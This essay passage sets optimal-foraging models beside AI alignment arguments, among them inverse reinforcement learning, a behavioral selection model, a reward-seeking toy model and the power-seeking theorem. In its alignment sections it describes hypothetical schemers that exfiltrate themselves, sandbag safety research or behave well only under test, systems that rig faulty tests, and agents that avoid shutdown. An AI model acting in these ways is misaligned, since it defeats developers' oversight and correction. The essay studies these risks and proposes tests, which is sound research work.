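Finding a host can make a wasp readier to leave if she already knows how many the patch held. Suppose that half of all patches contain four hosts and the rest contain none. A wasp that can tell from the scent that there were four has less reason to stay after finding one, because only three remain. A wasp that cannot tell the patches apart expects two hosts on average when she arrives, so finding one gives her more reason to stay, because she now knows that three remain. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer also describe a result from Iwasa and colleagues for prey scattered at random among patches.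 There, a find is no reason either to stay or to leave, so the best rule is to spend the same time in every patch.

The *Venturia* rule relies on scent being a good guide to the number of hosts. If an experimenter put host scent on an empty patch, a wasp following the rule would stay longer than in a patch with the same scent and real hosts, because each host she finds shortens her stay. Related species differ in whether finding a host makes a wasp more or less likely to stay. When Hutchinson and Gigerenzer wrote, researchers knew too little about most of these species' surroundings to say whether the theory explains the differences.

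### Good rules in artificial settings

In "self-control" experiments, animals tend to choose a small amount of food soon over a larger amount later, even when waiting would bring them more food in the long run. Suppose an animal can have two items after 5 seconds or five items after 20 seconds, and a 30-second pause follows each meal. The larger meal gives 5/50, or 0.10 items per second, and the smaller one gives 2/35, or 0.057. But if the animal counts only the wait before the food, the smaller meal gives 0.40 items per second and the larger one gives 0.25.

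Stephens and Anderson suggested in 2001 that animals use this short-term rule because it works well in patches. Suppose a forager has found two items in its first 5 seconds in a patch. It can stay and find three more in 15 seconds, or travel 30 seconds to the next patch and find two in 5 seconds. The short-term rates are 0.20 items per second for staying and 0.057 for leaving. The long-term rates, 0.10 and 0.057, also favor staying, but by a smaller margin. The short-term rule therefore leads to the right choice in the patch, even though it leads to the wrong one in the experiment. This may also help explain why Bateson and Kacelnik's starlings ignored the pause after eating.

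*The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues in a research group at the University of Bristol, applies this kind of reasoning to environments that change. It argues that models and experiments usually leave out two common features of natural environments, variation and autocorrelation. Autocorrelation means that conditions tend to be similar to those nearby or in the recent past. In the paper's simplest model, the environment switches between two states, such as rich and poor, with a fixed probability per unit of time. If a rich period has a 10 percent chance of ending each day, rich periods last ten days on average, and an animal that finds plenty of food today can expect plenty tomorrow.

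Autocorrelation can make it best to underestimate danger. Imagine an animal that has to survive 60 days before it can breed. Predators are either rare throughout or common throughout, with equal probability, and the animal can't tell which. A cautious animal has a 98 percent chance of surviving each day if predators are rare and 90 percent if they are common. A bold animal eats better but is more exposed, so its chances are 99 and 80 percent.

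| Period | Cautious animal survives | Bold animal survives |
|---|---|---|
| One day, predators rare or common with equal chance | 94% | 89.5% |
| 60 days, predators rare throughout | 30% | 55% |
| 60 days, predators common throughout | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 60 days, average of the two cases | 15% | 27% |

A cautious animal does better than a bold one over a single day. Over 60 days, both almost certainly die if predators are common, so selection depends mainly on how they do when predators are rare, and this favors boldness. An experimenter who tested the survivors' descendants one day at a time would think they were reckless. If the danger instead changed independently from day to day, caution would be better over any period.

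The group explains several other oddities similarly. Birds, insects and fish prefer a food source they learned about when they were hungry, even if another source is equally good or better. Evolutionary simulations show that this bias can be useful where rich and poor periods are long, the best food differs between them, and animals can't directly perceive which period they are in. Hunger is then a sign that times are poor, when a wrong choice does the most harm.

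This method starts with a puzzling bias and looks for the simplest realistic environment that would favor it, so it could easily produce just-so stories. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge this and ask modelers to predict which species should show a bias most strongly. For example, they expect some biases to be stronger in animals that eat fruit or nectar, which come in short-lived clumps, than in grazers. One such bias appears when food quality drops. Honeybees trained on a 50 percent sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20 percent solution than bees that have only ever had 20 percent. Researchers have found similar effects in bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. Diet or shared ancestry might explain this difference. The group suggests more direct tests, such as exposing animals to different rates of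 environmental change or letting fruit flies evolve under different rates.

A rule that falls short of the optimum can also have an advantage in unfamiliar conditions. Fawcett, Marshall and Higginson describe a model in which an evolved foraging rule was less accurate than the optimal strategy but extended to conditions similar to those the animals' ancestors had experienced. This gave the rule an important advantage in complex environments, where animals often encounter situations their ancestors never did.

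### What a correct prediction leaves open

If an optimality model predicts an animal's behavior correctly, the behavior matches the payoff in the model. But the animal's nervous system may contain nothing that represents that payoff, whether it is energy per second or eggs per minute. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto make this point in *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods* about dynamic programming, the method that Nonacs used to model foragers in danger. It finds the best strategy from an observer's point of view, and ecologists do not intend it as a description of the animal's thinking.

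The nests of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* illustrate the difference. Each nest is a cluster of hexagonal cells whose compact arrangement saves building material. Researchers have seen only 18 arrangements in nests of up to 15 cells, although 155 would use the least material. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe a better explanation, in which the wasp adds each cell where the combined age of the existing walls is greatest. This rule accounts for every observed arrangement except one, which could result from a small mistake. A wasp could follow it by sensing a chemical that fades as the walls age, without representing how much material the nest uses.

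Even a rule that predicts behavior in this much detail may not describe the mechanism. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* (2019) cautions that such rules are theoretical constructs, not machinery in the nervous system. For instance, each full flower might raise the bumblebee's level of excitement and each empty one lower it until she flies off, without her counting the empty flowers.

Human decisions can be just as hard to interpret. A simple decision tree that considers one piece of information at a time predicted about 88 percent of London magistrates' bail decisions in cases that researchers had not used to build it. The magistrates said they weighed many factors, and a rule that used all the factors also predicted their decisions well, so the researchers could not tell from the decisions alone how the magistrates had made them.

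Other measurements can help distinguish between mechanisms that lead to the same choices. For example, people might decide which of two two-digit numbers is larger by comparing the first digits and looking at the second only if the first are equal. This would always give the right answer, but the second digits affect how long people take to decide even when the first digits differ, so Hutchinson and Gigerenzer reject that explanation. Errors can also help. Ants returning from a winding trip make small, systematic errors in direction. To explain these, researchers proposed that an ant averages the directions of its outward steps, giving longer steps more weight.

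### Many goals fit the same behavior

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem mathematically. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an observed policy and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal, which is the reverse of the usual procedure. Researchers hope to use it, for example, to learn what people want by watching what they do.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. They assumed that the agent behaves optimally in a known environment with a finite number of states. The reward function R assigns a number to each state, and rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step. Let P_π contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and let P_a contain the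 same probabilities if the agent takes action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a and in every state,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total future reward expected from each state under the policy. The condition means that the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. A reward of zero in every state always satisfies it, because every action then leads to the same total reward.

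Suppose a bird can fly in one step between a lawn, a pond and a hedge, and it always flies to the lawn and stays there. Ng and Russell's condition then requires only that neither the pond nor the hedge has a higher reward than the lawn. Rewards of 10 for the lawn, 7 for the pond and 0 for the hedge fit the bird's behavior. So do rewards of 10, 0 and 7, and rewards of 0 for all three. Ng and Russell suggested preferring reward functions that are small and make the observed policy clearly better than its alternatives, which narrows the choice but adds no evidence about what the bird wants.

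An experimenter can get more evidence by changing the bird's options. If the bird flies to the pond when a net covers the lawn, the pond's reward must be at least as high as the hedge's. To find out how much higher, the experimenter could offer the bird a choice between a day at the pond and a gamble that gives it a day at either the lawn or the hedge. If the bird is indifferent when the chance of getting the lawn is 70 percent, the pond's reward is 70 percent of the way from the hedge's to the lawn's. The experimenter would still not know whether the bird likes the lawn for its worms or its open view. Finding out would take another test, perhaps offering a lawn without worms.

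### When the agent may be making mistakes

These experiments work only if the bird chooses optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop that assumption. They explain behavior with a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner might be perfect, shortsighted or perverse. They show that for any reward function, some planner would turn it into the observed behavior. The patch example was a mild case of the same ambiguity, since the bird that stayed too long could have been maximizing efficiency or misjudging travel time.

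A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the planner and the reward function. They then describe some absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent perfectly maximizes a reward for doing exactly what it does.
- The agent perfectly minimizes its reward, which is lowest when it does exactly what it does.
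- The agent gets no reward from anything, and its planner produces the observed behavior regardless.

Each of these absurd explanations can be made by adding a short, fixed amount of code to a program that produces the behavior. No correct explanation can be much shorter than the shortest such program, because running the explanation's planner on its reward function also produces the behavior. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives another explanation of the same behavior, at nearly the same length. Simplicity therefore cannot rule out the absurd explanations or the reversed version of the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less conclusively, that the explanation people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones.

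For example, one bird might love the lawn and always choose what it likes most, while another hates the lawn and always chooses what it likes least. Both fly to the lawn, go to the pond when a net covers the lawn, and respond to the gamble in the same way. No further experiment on their choices would distinguish them. Natural selection would not favor either bird, because they eat the same worms and leave the same number of offspring.

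An ecologist who only wants to predict where the bird will fly can reasonably treat these as two descriptions of the same bird. But someone who wanted to please the bird would need to know which description was right, because they would give it more lawn if the first were true and less if the second were. Developers who want an AI system to learn people's preferences from their behavior have the same problem, because a system that attributed the wrong preferences to people could predict their choices perfectly and still do the opposite of what they want.

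Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that solving the problem requires what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot provide. One such assumption might be that people usually choose what they prefer and make only certain kinds of mistakes. Ecologists make a similar assumption when they treat an animal's choices as roughly good for whatever it is maximizing. They can then measure some of its likely mistakes separately, for instance by training a bird on a timing task to see how well it judges 40 seconds.

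Evidence from inside the agent can narrow the possibilities further. Biologists can record nerve activity, and AI researchers can examine and alter a system's internal computations. But both still need an assumption connecting what they find to what the agent wants. If a nerve cell fires faster as the bird approaches the lawn, the recording alone does not show whether the bird is attracted or alarmed.

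## What do alignment arguments look like when written as optimality models?

The bare argument for reward-seeking does not specify what else a system could have learned or what limits its choices. Alignment researchers have made more detailed arguments, and we can rewrite three of them in the ecologists' form, with a decision variable, a currency, constraints and a prediction. The behavioral selection model compares motivations by how strongly training would reinforce them. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, presents a toy model of how reward-seeking competes with narrower habits. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about which actions are best for most possible goals.

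### The behavioral selection model

In this model, an AI system's decisions come from many cognitive patterns acting together. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside the system that affects its behavior. For example, a litter-picking robot might contain a circuit that makes it reach whenever litter is in view. A pattern is influential if removing it would greatly change the system's behavior in many situations. A motivation is a pattern that makes the system more likely to take an action when the pattern represents that action as leading to a given outcome.

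The model has the same parts as a foraging model:

- The decision variable is what the system does in each training situation.
- The currency is how much influence a pattern has in deployment, when developers put the trained system to use. In the simplest version, reward stands in for this influence, because reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind highly rewarded actions.
- The constraints are how training turns actions into reward and influence, which patterns can arise in the first place, and what the system knows and can do.
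- The prediction is that the patterns with the most influence in deployment will tend to be those whose own effects in training gave them that influence.

A causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, shows how training turns actions into influence. For a coding system, arrows might run from the code it writes to the number of tests the code passes and to the quality score a second AI gives it. Both lead to reward, which leads to influence in deployment. That influence leads to whatever the deployed system brings about, such as profit for its developer or power for itself.

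A researcher estimates how fit a motivation is by finding its goal on the graph and asking whether pursuing that goal would also increase the motivation's own influence. Suppose one of ten tests is faulty and rejects correct code. A system that wants to write correct code passes nine. One that wants to pass tests adds a special case for the faulty test and passes all ten. Wanting to pass tests is therefore fitter than the motivation the developers intended, wanting to write correct code. Wanting to pass tests is still not as fit as possible, because it ignores the score for quality.

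A goal can also be fit without being a cause of reward. A system whose goal is a high number in the training log will try to pass tests if that is the best way to raise the number. But if it learns to edit the log, and training uses a separate copy of the reward, it can achieve its goal without earning reward, and training will stop reinforcing that goal. A goal's fitness can therefore change as the system becomes more capable.

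### Different motivations with the same reward

Three kinds of motivation can be maximally fit on such a graph, meaning no other motivation would gain more influence. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment, or something that leads to it almost directly, such as reward. Reward-seekers are the most familiar type of fitness-seeker, but Redwood Research argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that some other types are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

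Schemers earn reward because they want something that influence in deployment would help them get, such as long-term power.

A system with a mixture of narrow drives can earn as much reward in training as a reward-seeker if the drives cover every training situation and have the right relative strengths. A coding system, for example, might have one drive to satisfy tests, another to write code that looks tidy and another to close every bracket it opens. None of these drives involves reward or a long-term plan.

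Systems with these motivations behave alike in ordinary training but can behave differently elsewhere. Developers can tell some of these motivations apart with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer the system a high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

| What the system wants | In ordinary training | In an honest test | In deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Earns the most reward it can | Accepts the offer | Probably does what it thinks a grader would reward |
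| Influence in deployment | Earns the most reward it can | Refuses, so that developers will deploy it | Tries to keep its influence |
| Long-term power | Earns the most reward it can | Refuses, unless accepting helps its plan | Tries to gain power when it has a good chance |
| Many narrow things | Earns the most reward it can | Depends on the drives | Depends on the drives, and may change little |

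A schemer matches the others in training only if performing well is its best available plan. It might instead try to copy itself out of the developer's computers or deliberately do poor safety research, and either could reduce its influence. It might also mistake a test for a real opportunity to seize power and give itself away. Any of these would make it less than maximally fit.

### How the starting point can decide the outcome

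When two motivations earn the same reward, something other than reward has to determine which one training produces. In the model, "implicit priors" are everything besides selection on behavior that makes a motivation more or less likely. The model's proponents compare training to Bayesian reasoning, in which a person starts with a probability for each hypothesis and adjusts it in light of evidence. Reward acts like the evidence, so a motivation that was common from the start can end up more common than one that earns slightly more reward. Many current language models probably finish reinforcement learning without adopting some tricks that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them.

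Several considerations shift the priors in different directions. Pretraining on human text may make humanlike motives common from the start. A single general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of drives, which would favor fitness-seekers and schemers. Carlsmith weighs two arguments about scheming that also apply here, that many goals lead to it and that it takes extra reasoning. Because of the extra reasoning, any pressure for speed favors narrow drives. A schemer that never has occasion to do anything but earn reward might gradually turn into a reward-seeker. The model doesn't quantify any of these effects.

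Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, worked out mathematically how starting points matter in a simple case. A system chooses at random among several fixed policies, using policy i with probability wᵢ. Training changes only how often the system uses each policy. Each policy has a parameter, and wᵢ is proportional to e raised to that parameter. Let rᵢ be the average reward that policy i earns, and R the average for the whole system. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, changes policy i's parameter at the rate

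wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

A policy gains more the further its reward is above average and the more often the system already uses it. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that any policy with less than the highest average reward eventually disappears. If two policies share the highest reward, the one that starts out more common keeps increasing its lead.

Suppose a coding system fails 90 percent of the time, succeeds out of a wish to help 6 percent of the time and succeeds out of a wish for reward 4 percent of the time. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. Once training has cut failures to 1 percent, the wish to help accounts for about 92 percent of successes, up from 60 percent. If the starting shares of the two wishes were swapped, the record of rewards would be identical, but the wish for reward would account for about 92 percent of successes instead.

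Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes simulations of this kind, in which aligned and misaligned reasoning succeed equally often in training but not elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two looked the same throughout training. Only the run in which aligned reasoning was more common at the start went well in new situations.

In another of Geodesic's simulations, a system could do a task properly, which worked 80 percent of the time, or cheat, which always worked. If cheating was rare enough at the start, the system first learned to do the task properly, but with enough training it switched to cheating. A prediction therefore needs to specify both the system's starting behavior and the length of training. When each update depended on only a few attempts, runs with the same starting point could also end differently by chance. Geodesic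 warns that these toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

Barzdukas and colleagues produced the effect in real language models, but they deliberately built the competing policies into them. They trained a small model on example answers until it answered multiple-choice questions about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice tried to answer questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical.

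The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning using only questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers. After training, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labeled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on the same questions labeled B. Training on label B had the opposite effect, and several larger models showed the same pattern. The experiment shows that reward can change which policy a model uses without removing its ability to do the task, but not how often ordinary training produces such cleanly separated policies.

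Developers also do some of the selecting. They test a system before releasing it, and if they dislike what they find, they change the training and try again. A reward-seeker is then no longer maximally fit, because it can fail a sound test. A system with a mixture of drives that includes rigging faulty tests can fail in similar ways. Schemers and influence-seekers want to be deployed, so they have a reason to pass. Repeated testing might favor the motivations developers intended, or it might favor schemers that are good at escaping notice. It might also produce systems that recognize tests and behave well only in them. Predicting which will happen would require measuring how well the tests detect each kind of motivation.

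### What could count against the behavioral selection model?

The model's definition of a motivation is broad enough to cover any behavior. If a system apologizes in one situation and deletes a file in another, we can say it is motivated to apologize in the first and to delete the file in the second. This resembles the absurd explanation from the previous section, in which an agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does. The model's proponents point out this breadth themselves and consider it useful because it lets them describe systems that plan ahead, systems that run on reflexes, and everything in between in the same terms.

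But a description that can fit any behavior makes no predictions until something restricts it. The causal graph rules out motivations that earn little reward in training. It rules out little behavior in deployment, because almost any deployment behavior could come from some mixture of narrow drives that earns full reward in training. Any further restriction has to come from the implicit priors.

A researcher could make this concrete by limiting the number of motivations used to describe a system. For example, if a coding system rigs faulty tests in Python, the researcher could attribute this to a single motivation to pass tests, and predict that the system will also rig faulty tests in other programming languages. If it doesn't, the researcher may add a second motivation, but then has to test the longer description in situations other than the ones that suggested it.

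The behavioral selection model meets the standards for optimality models best in its currency. Ecologists have to argue that energy per second is a good substitute for fitness, whereas developers write the reward function before training and can record every reward. This advantage shrinks once developers' own judgments also determine which systems survive, because those judgments are harder to specify in advance. The model's options are less completely specified, since nobody can list every mixture of drives that a system might learn.

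The constraints are the weakest part because the implicit priors cover everything except selection on behavior, so a researcher can blame them for any failed prediction. For example, a researcher who expects a reward-seeker and finds a mixture of narrow drives can conclude that the priors favored narrow drives. To prevent this, researchers could estimate the priors from the system's behavior before reinforcement learning begins. Barzdukas and colleagues were able to do this because each policy's output included its name, but ordinary motivations are much harder to identify.

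The model's proponents present it as a simplification that organizes arguments people already make. Their general argument for its central claim is that a capable system is good at bringing things about, so patterns that bring about their own selection should become common. They also expect the model to fail in some cases. For example, early penalties might stop a system from ever trying a subtler way to cheat. The outcome would then depend on the order of events in training, which a graph of a single training episode leaves out.

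According to a 2026 clarification, the model omits the effects of reflection. A system that thinks about its own motivations may change them, and this could matter more than anything in the graph. Motivations may also keep changing in deployment as systems gain memory and communicate with each other, much as culture shapes what people want. These are reasonable limits for a simplified model, but they give its defenders more ways to explain a failed prediction. A test would be more informative if researchers first established that the system had little opportunity to reflect or learn from other systems.

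### A toy model of reward-seeking

Working out what the grader rewards can help on any graded task, so training on more kinds of tasks may strengthen reward-seeking and weaken narrow drives. The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows when this effect should be large enough for reward-seeking to outcompete those drives.

The model calls each kind of training task, together with its grader, an environment. It sorts a system's attempts in an environment into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. The decision variable is p, the probability that an attempt involves such reasoning. Let S be the average reward on attempts with it, which the post calls reward-seeking skill, and L the average reward on attempts without it, called local skill. The currency is

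expected reward = pS + (1 − p)L

The constraints are the starting values of p, S and L, how fast each can change, and how much a change in one environment carries over to others. The prediction is the value of p after training.

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. Training adjusts their log-odds, which for p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If training uses gradient ascent and all three have the same learning rate, their log-odds change at these rates:

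- for p, p(1 − p)(S − L)
- for S, pS(1 − S)
- for L, (1 − p)L(1 − L)

Suppose a system reasons about reward in 1 percent of its attempts and earns an average of 0.7 when it does and 0.4 when it does not. Then p initially rises at a rate of about 0.003, S at about 0.002 and L at about 0.24. Local skill improves about 80 times as fast as reward-seeking spreads at first, because 99 percent of attempts exercise local skill. By the time local skill reaches 0.7, p has risen only to about 1.01 percent. Local skill then starts to earn more than reasoning about reward does, and training begins to reduce reward-seeking.

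In this example, reward-seeking loses because the system gets good at the task without it before reward-seeking has time to spread. This happens even though pursuing reward produces more highly rewarded behavior at the start, as in the bare argument, and training strengthens whatever earns reward. Reward-seeking could win in a single environment if it started out more common, if local skill improved slowly, or if reward-seeking skill improved especially fast.

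More environments can reverse the result. Suppose all environments start with the numbers above and are equally similar. Half of any change in p or S carries over to each of the other environments, but improvements in local skill do not carry over. With N environments, the log-odds of p and S change 1 + (N − 1)/2 times as fast as before, while those of L change at the same rate.

With 160 environments, this factor is about 80, which cancels local skill's initial advantage. In the equations, reward-seeking skill then stays ahead and reward-seeking takes over. With 40 environments, local skill catches up while p is still below 2 percent. The outcome in this example depends roughly on p multiplied by the number of environments, so a system that starts out reasoning about reward in 0.1 percent of its attempts would need about 1,600 environments for reward-seeking to take over. The post reports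 a similar relationship in its own calculations. In its simulations with environments that differed from each other, more variety still favored reward-seeking. Those simulations assumed that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as local skill.

That assumption may be false. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out in the comments that arithmetic is also useful in many environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. If skills like arithmetic or careful debugging carry over better than skill at working out what graders reward, training on more varied tasks could make reward-seeking less common. Another reader suggested adding a cost for reasoning about reward, which might make such reasoning not worthwhile in environments where local skill is easy to learn.

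The post calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic. One is that skill learned without thinking about reward does not help on attempts that involve thinking about reward. A system that has learned to write better code would presumably do so in both cases, and the post notes that allowing for this would make it easier for reward-seeking to win. The model also assumes that a system can eventually earn full reward with or without reasoning about reward. If some tests are faulty and a system can learn to exploit them only by thinking about the grader, its performance would level off lower without that reasoning than with it. Long enough training could then favor reward-seeking even in a single environment.

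To apply the model to a real system, researchers would need to measure how often the system reasons about reward before training, how much that reasoning changes its score in each environment, how fast each kind of skill improves, and how well each kind carries over to other environments. *Physics of RL* proposes doing this in language models small enough to study closely. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about reward helps, and first train a language model on examples of such reasoning so that it occurs often enough to observe. They would then train the language model in one environment at a time, checking whether its progress follows the predicted curves and measuring what carries over. Finally, they would train it in several environments at once to check whether greater variety lets reward-seeking win from a lower starting point.

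This toy model meets the standards better than the behavioral selection model does, though it covers much less. Its currency is fixed, and researchers could measure its constraints without first seeing how training ends. If reward-seeking won where the equations, given those measurements, predicted it would lose, the model would be wrong about that system. Its options are crude because "local" covers everything from honest competence to a narrow habit of rigging tests. Sorting attempts would also be difficult, since a system's written reasoning might not mention reward even when expected reward affects its behavior. Until somebody measures how well the different skills carry over, the same equations can explain either more or less reward-seeking.

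### The power-seeking theorem

The behavioral selection model and the toy model both start from a particular training process, but Turner and colleagues started from the environment and asked what would be best for an agent whose goal is unknown. They wanted to clarify the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying operational and acquiring resources, because these help with so many goals.

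Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making. An agent moves among a finite number of states, and its action in each state determines the probability of each next state. The decision variable is the agent's policy. The currency is the total reward from the states the agent visits, discounted over time by a factor γ, as in Ng and Russell's analysis. The constraints are the actions available in each state and where they lead. The prediction is that, for most reward functions, optimal policies choose actions that keep more options open.

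For example, suppose an agent can shut down or walk into a hallway with three rooms. Once it shuts down or enters a room, it stays there forever, and its goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the three rooms and the shutdown state, one to each, in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, one of the rooms does, so the agent should walk into the hallway.

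The theorem generalizes this argument from symmetry. If the possibilities that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, with the same structure but different states, the action with more possibilities is optimal for more reward functions. "Most" here means most of the ways to distribute the same rewards among the states. The result does not depend on the agent having a humanlike wish for power.

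Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well an agent that starts there can do on average across a range of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the greatest total reward the agent could collect from state s onward. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't change it. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random reward. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards.

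These options matter only if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. If γ is 0, only the next state's reward counts, and the hallway is no more likely than shutdown to have the higher reward. The difference in power is also small when the agent can easily undo its choice. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' power differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. The theorem therefore matters most for choices that are hard to reverse, such as shutting down.

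An agent can also have more power in this sense without taking anything from anyone. The agent in the hallway has more options than it would after shutting down just because it is still running. Arguments that AI systems will disempower humanity require the stronger claim that taking control away from people is useful for achieving most goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defenses of the instrumental convergence thesis and argues that none of them establishes a version strong enough to support those arguments.

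Another objection is that developers do not obtain AI systems by drawing optimal policies at random. Training often falls short of the optimum, and a trained system may not be maximizing any reward function over states. Counting reward functions also does not show how likely each one is. In the hallway example, a developer who wants an agent that shuts down can choose one of the 6 arrangements that favor shutdown, and the existence of the other 18 does not affect that choice. Turner and colleagues presented their result as a theory of optimal policies and expected later work to extend it to learned ones.

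*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) does some of that work by extending the analysis to policies whose total reward is within a small amount of the best possible. If one action leads to much more power than another for optimal agents, it also does so for agents close enough to optimal. This answers the objection that real systems maximize imperfectly. It does not address systems that maximize nothing in particular or whose goals developers have chosen carefully.

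A later result does not assume optimality and covers decision-making procedures that someone can redirect toward different outcomes by changing a parameter. In a forum discussion of that result, Elstner agrees that Turner's theorems are about selecting from a whole collection of agents, and that this is weaker than showing that a particular agent will probably seek power. Elstner adds that Victoria Krakovna's extension of the theorems applies more directly to individual trained agents.

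The theorem specifies its options and constraints more completely than any foraging model does, because the researchers defined the environment mathematically. But it doesn't specify the currency, which here is the agent's reward function, whereas ecologists do specify theirs. A model of a forager that maximizes energy per second predicts specific behavior, which a real forager may not show. An agent with an unknown reward function can shut down without contradicting the theorem, since some reward functions favor shutting down.

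The theorem's history also shows that a proof makes only some errors easy to find and correct. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner softened an earlier claim that agents tend to seek states that give them more control over the future. He had noticed that a relationship he had proved was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. Anyone could confirm that flaw by checking the algebra, but an error in applying the theorem to trained systems would be harder to find because no proof covers that step.

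Researchers could test this step in a simple case by training a separate agent on each of the 24 arrangements of rewards in the hallway example and counting how many avoid shutdown. If training always found the best policy, 18 would. A different count would show how far training departs from the optimum in this example. The same experiment with language models would be much harder to interpret, because researchers would first need to know which goals training tends to give those models to predict how many should resist shutdown.

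## Have predictions about trained AI systems been tested this way?

Researchers have tested some predictions about trained AI systems much as ecologists test theirs. The easiest cases are simple agents in simulated food patches, where researchers choose the currency and most of the constraints and can calculate the best behavior. It is harder to predict whether a language model will answer a question or say it doesn't know, because that depends on its confidence, which nobody can observe directly. Reward-seeking is harder still to predict, because it depends on what the model believes about its grader.

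### Artificial agents in food patches

Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained twelve neural network agents to forage in a simulated world, a flat square 32 meters across with two round patches. An agent earned a reward for every time step it spent in a patch, but each reward was about 1 percent smaller than the last. When the agent entered one patch, the other refilled. A patch darkened as its reward shrank, so an agent could see its current reward level.

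The researchers wrote the gain curve themselves. It has the same exponential form as the dung fly curve, so the marginal value theorem gives the same leaving condition:

e^(λt) − λt = 1 + λT

Here t is the length of the stay, T is the travel time, and λ is the rate at which the reward falls, 0.01 per step. The best stay is about 69 steps if travel takes 30 steps, and about 93 if it takes 60.

During training, the distance to the patches varied at random between 5 and 12 meters. The researchers then tested each agent 50 times at each of four distances. The agents left patches after 122 steps on average, well before the reward ran out, and stayed about 10 steps longer for each extra meter. But like most of the animals in Nonacs's survey, they stayed too long, by an average of 15.8 steps. The true overstay is probably a little higher, because the researchers calculated the best length of stay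 from the average reward each agent actually earned. An agent that overstays earns less, which makes a longer stay look best.

The theorem's currency is average reward per step, but the training algorithm maximized discounted reward. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 percent, a reward 58 steps away, the length of the average journey, counts for 56 percent of its full value. An agent that leaves a patch gives up immediate reward for reward after a journey, so discounting makes it best to stay longer.

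Wispinski and colleagues trained three agents at each of four discount rates. The agents trained to discount the future less stayed closer to the theorem's prediction. When the researchers recalculated the best stay for each agent's own discount rate, the average overstay fell from 15.8 steps to 0.9, which was not significantly different from zero. This correction has much better support than the one Cowie made to his great tit model, because the researchers set the discount rates themselves and did not have to infer them from the stays.

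The average error is small because larger errors in opposite directions cancel out. Even after the correction, the agents stayed too long at 6 and 8 meters and left too early at 12. They adjusted to distance in the right direction but by too little, as the honeybees did with their loads. Such errors reduce reward only slightly. If the journey takes 58 steps, an agent that stays 16 steps longer than is optimal loses less than 1 percent of its reward per step, so training puts little pressure on it to leave sooner.

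These agents were model-free, meaning they learned by trial and error which actions brought reward, without learning to predict how their surroundings would change. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) compared two model-free algorithms with DreamerV2, which also learns a world model that predicts what an agent will see and what reward it will get if it takes a series of actions. The agents' two-dimensional world again had two patches that gave about 1 percent less reward at each step, this time 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. Since the agents moved one square per step, the best stays are about 24, 30, 35 and 40 steps, respectively.

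The DreamerV2 agent came close to these values. At three or more of the four distances, the theorem's prediction fell within the middle half of the agent's stays, though the agent tended to stay somewhat too long. PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, did much worse. None of the four predictions fell within the middle half of its agent's stays, and the agent's average stay was longest where the theorem predicted the shortest, so it did not show the trend that appears in nearly all the animal studies. R2D2, the other model-free algorithm, did not learn the task at all.

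Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate, rather than reward maximization alone, leads agents to leave patches efficiently. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because Wispinski's model-free agents also came close to the best time to stay in each patch once the researchers allowed for discounting. Those agents had about 80 times as much training, 120 million steps against 1.5 million. A world model may speed up learning when to leave without being necessary for it. Fonseca and colleagues also did not tune any algorithm's settings, so PPO might have done better with different ones.

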